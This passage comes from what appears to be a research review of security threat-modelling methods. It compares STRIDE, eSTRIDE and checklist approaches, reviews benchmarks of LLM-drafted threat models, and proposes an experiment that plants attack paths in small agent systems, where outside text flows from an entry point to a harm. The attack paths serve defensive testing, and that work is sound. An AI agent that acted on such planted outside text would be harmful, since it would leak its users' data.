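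The reference set in this study was STRIDE's own catalogue of typical threats, arranged in 12 trees. Two experts decided which entries applied to the system, and counted an entry as overlooked if a team's report had no example of it. The students had this catalogue while they worked, so the low recall shows that they didn't get through a long checklist, perhaps because the number of entries overwhelmed them, as Scandariato and colleagues suspect. A company that relies on a long flat checklist is likely to have the same problem.

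The scoring also worked against unusual discoveries, because a threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry in the catalogue. A real attack through five components could have been scored as a false positive if the catalogue didn't include it.

Tuma expected analysts' performance to rise in proportion to how much of the system they examined at once, from single components to pairs and then to whole chains. Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, tested the step from single components to pairs with 27 teams of students. Teams using STRIDE per element found 62% of the threats, while teams using STRIDE per interaction found 49%. In both groups, 60% of the reported threats were correct.

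The wider scope thus did worse, though the evidence is modest. The difference in recall had a p-value of 0.028, but a strict correction for the three outcomes tested would require a value below 0.017. One plausible reason is that STRIDE per interaction has a more complicated reference table. The experiment also provides little evidence about tracing attack paths, because a pair of components is still far from a whole path.

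In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE on whole scenarios, working with practitioners from the car industry. eSTRIDE is a variant Tuma had helped to develop, in which analysts follow a scenario through the system instead of going element by element. Both methods produced the same number of threats in the time available, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones. This is the most encouraging evidence for following connections, but it comes from only 15 people at two companies, with one team per method at each, according to Tuma's preprint. The eSTRIDE teams also analysed the system's assets, which STRIDE doesn't require, and that may have helped them recognise what was important. According to Tuma's thesis, eSTRIDE isn't suitable for full coverage because it deliberately skips low-priority threats.

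Data flow diagrams may be less useful for checking a finished list of threats than their prominence in these methods suggests. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Mbaka and colleagues found written descriptions of the system and its threats sometimes more useful than the diagrams for judging how much an analysis covers. A good description can also include the connections, as the table of ten flows does for the mail assistant. The finding may not apply to discovering paths that nobody has listed, which is a different task from judging someone else's list.

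### Threat models drafted by language models

Language models can draft a threat model in minutes, so a team might partly make up for missed threats by running more analyses. Researchers have tested this idea with all three measures of completeness, and the results depend heavily on the measure.

LLM-based tools do rather poorly when compared with human analysts. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with four sets of results from human novices and experts. The threat models were all for two applications that use biometric authentication. The tools' threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but performance was low overall and especially weak on expert-level threats. The prompting approach mattered about as much as the underlying model's reasoning ability. Software matched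 the threats by the similarity of their wording, which may have missed some matches that a person would have recognised.

*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three older models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models fell short of experts in depth and reliability, but also suggested plausible threats that weren't in the reference set. A strict count would treat these as errors even if they were real.

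The figures are far better when tools are tested against known vulnerabilities. Adamov and colleagues tested their own tool, ThreMoLIA, running on GPT-5, and Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE to a diagram. They used two applications built with deliberate flaws for security training. Neither tool was given the list of flaws. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

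| Application | Known flaws | ThreMoLIA | Microsoft's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat, a cloud system | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| VulnBank, a banking application | 63 | 58 | 35 |
| **Total** | **70** | **65 (93%)** | **39 (56%)** |

Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in the bank's AI customer support. Excluding those ten, it covered 39 of 60 flaws and ThreMoLIA covered 55, so the AI flaws explain only part of the difference. However, ThreMoLIA's 58 on VulnBank combines two runs with extra documentation. It covered 46 with only the data flow diagram.

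The score has no penalty for false positives, so a tool that listed every known threat could get 100%. Adamov and colleagues argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw, and that the number of valid threats has no upper limit. This is reasonable, but a longer list still takes longer to review. GPT-5 may also have seen these public applications in training. The researchers renamed them to reduce this risk, but the model could still recognize a familiar design. They give no separate result for threats that span components, and the seven AzureGoat flaws are mostly standard ones, such as database injection and badly configured storage.

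Other tests also leave completeness uncertain. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight models on sorting threats to 5G networks into the STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or well enough to be reliable. The test also covered only the sorting of known threats, which is easier to score than finding new ones. Leo and colleagues acknowledge that the panel of language models that rated ThreatForest's trees can share blind spots with the model that wrote them. A judge from a different model family agreed with the panel to within one grade in 97.6% of cases. This agreement supports the grades, but the panel and the judge could still overlook the same missing branch.

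People who use these drafts may not correct them. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat validation* (2024) reports a pilot in which 41 participants checked lists of threats, some with help from a language model. The groups with a model accepted more false threats. All 21 participants who got the model's advice took its first answer. Only two of them had hands-on experience in security, so inexperience may explain much of this.

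### An experiment that would compare them

None of these studies compares a flat checklist with a structured method on cross-boundary threats in the same agent system. The car industry study is closest in design, but its systems weren't agents. ChainFuzzer compared searches with and without chains of tools, but a program did the searching rather than an analyst with a checklist.

The open and closed versions of the mail assistant suggest a way to measure completeness. Researchers could build several small agent systems, each with one planted attack path between components. Each system would have a second version with the same components and settings, but with a connection changed to close the path. Researchers would run the attack on both versions to confirm that it works only when the path is open. This avoids the usual problem with reference sets, because the builders know which path they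 planted.

They would then assign teams of practitioners at random to four groups, all with the same written description and the same amount of time.

| Group | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Checklist | Judges each entry of OWASP's Top 10 for agents separately |
| Checklist with diagram | Does the same, with a data flow diagram to look at |
| STRIDE per element | Works through the questions for each element |
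| Path tracing | Follows outside text from each entry point to each possible harm |

The group with both a checklist and a diagram is needed to tell whether path tracing itself helps or whether any team does better with a diagram. Each team would analyse some open systems and some closed ones, but never both twins of a pair. To get credit for a planted path, a team would have to name the entry point, the connections and the harm. Reporting that path in the closed twin would count as a false alarm. Assessors would see all findings in a common format that hides which method the team used.

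Teams would also find threats that nobody had planted. The researchers could test these on the running system and add the ones that work to the reference set for every group. They should count flaws within single components separately, because a team that spends all its time on paths may overlook an exposed password.

The experiment would have to be larger than most of the earlier ones. Suppose teams with a checklist find a planted path 30% of the time and teams that trace paths find it 60% of the time. With one path per team, the researchers would need about 42 teams in each of these two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Planting several paths per team would reduce the number of teams needed, though not in proportion, because a good team will tend to find all of them. Running a trial with language models first would be much cheaper than using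 teams and could expose faults in the design.

The comparison between twins would be the most informative result. If checklist teams report the leak as often in the closed version as in the open one, the checklist has made them suspicious without helping them see the connection. If they tell the versions apart nearly as well as the path tracers do, they must be using their own judgement to fill in the connections the checklist leaves out, and the weakness of flat checklists would matter much less in practice than in theory.
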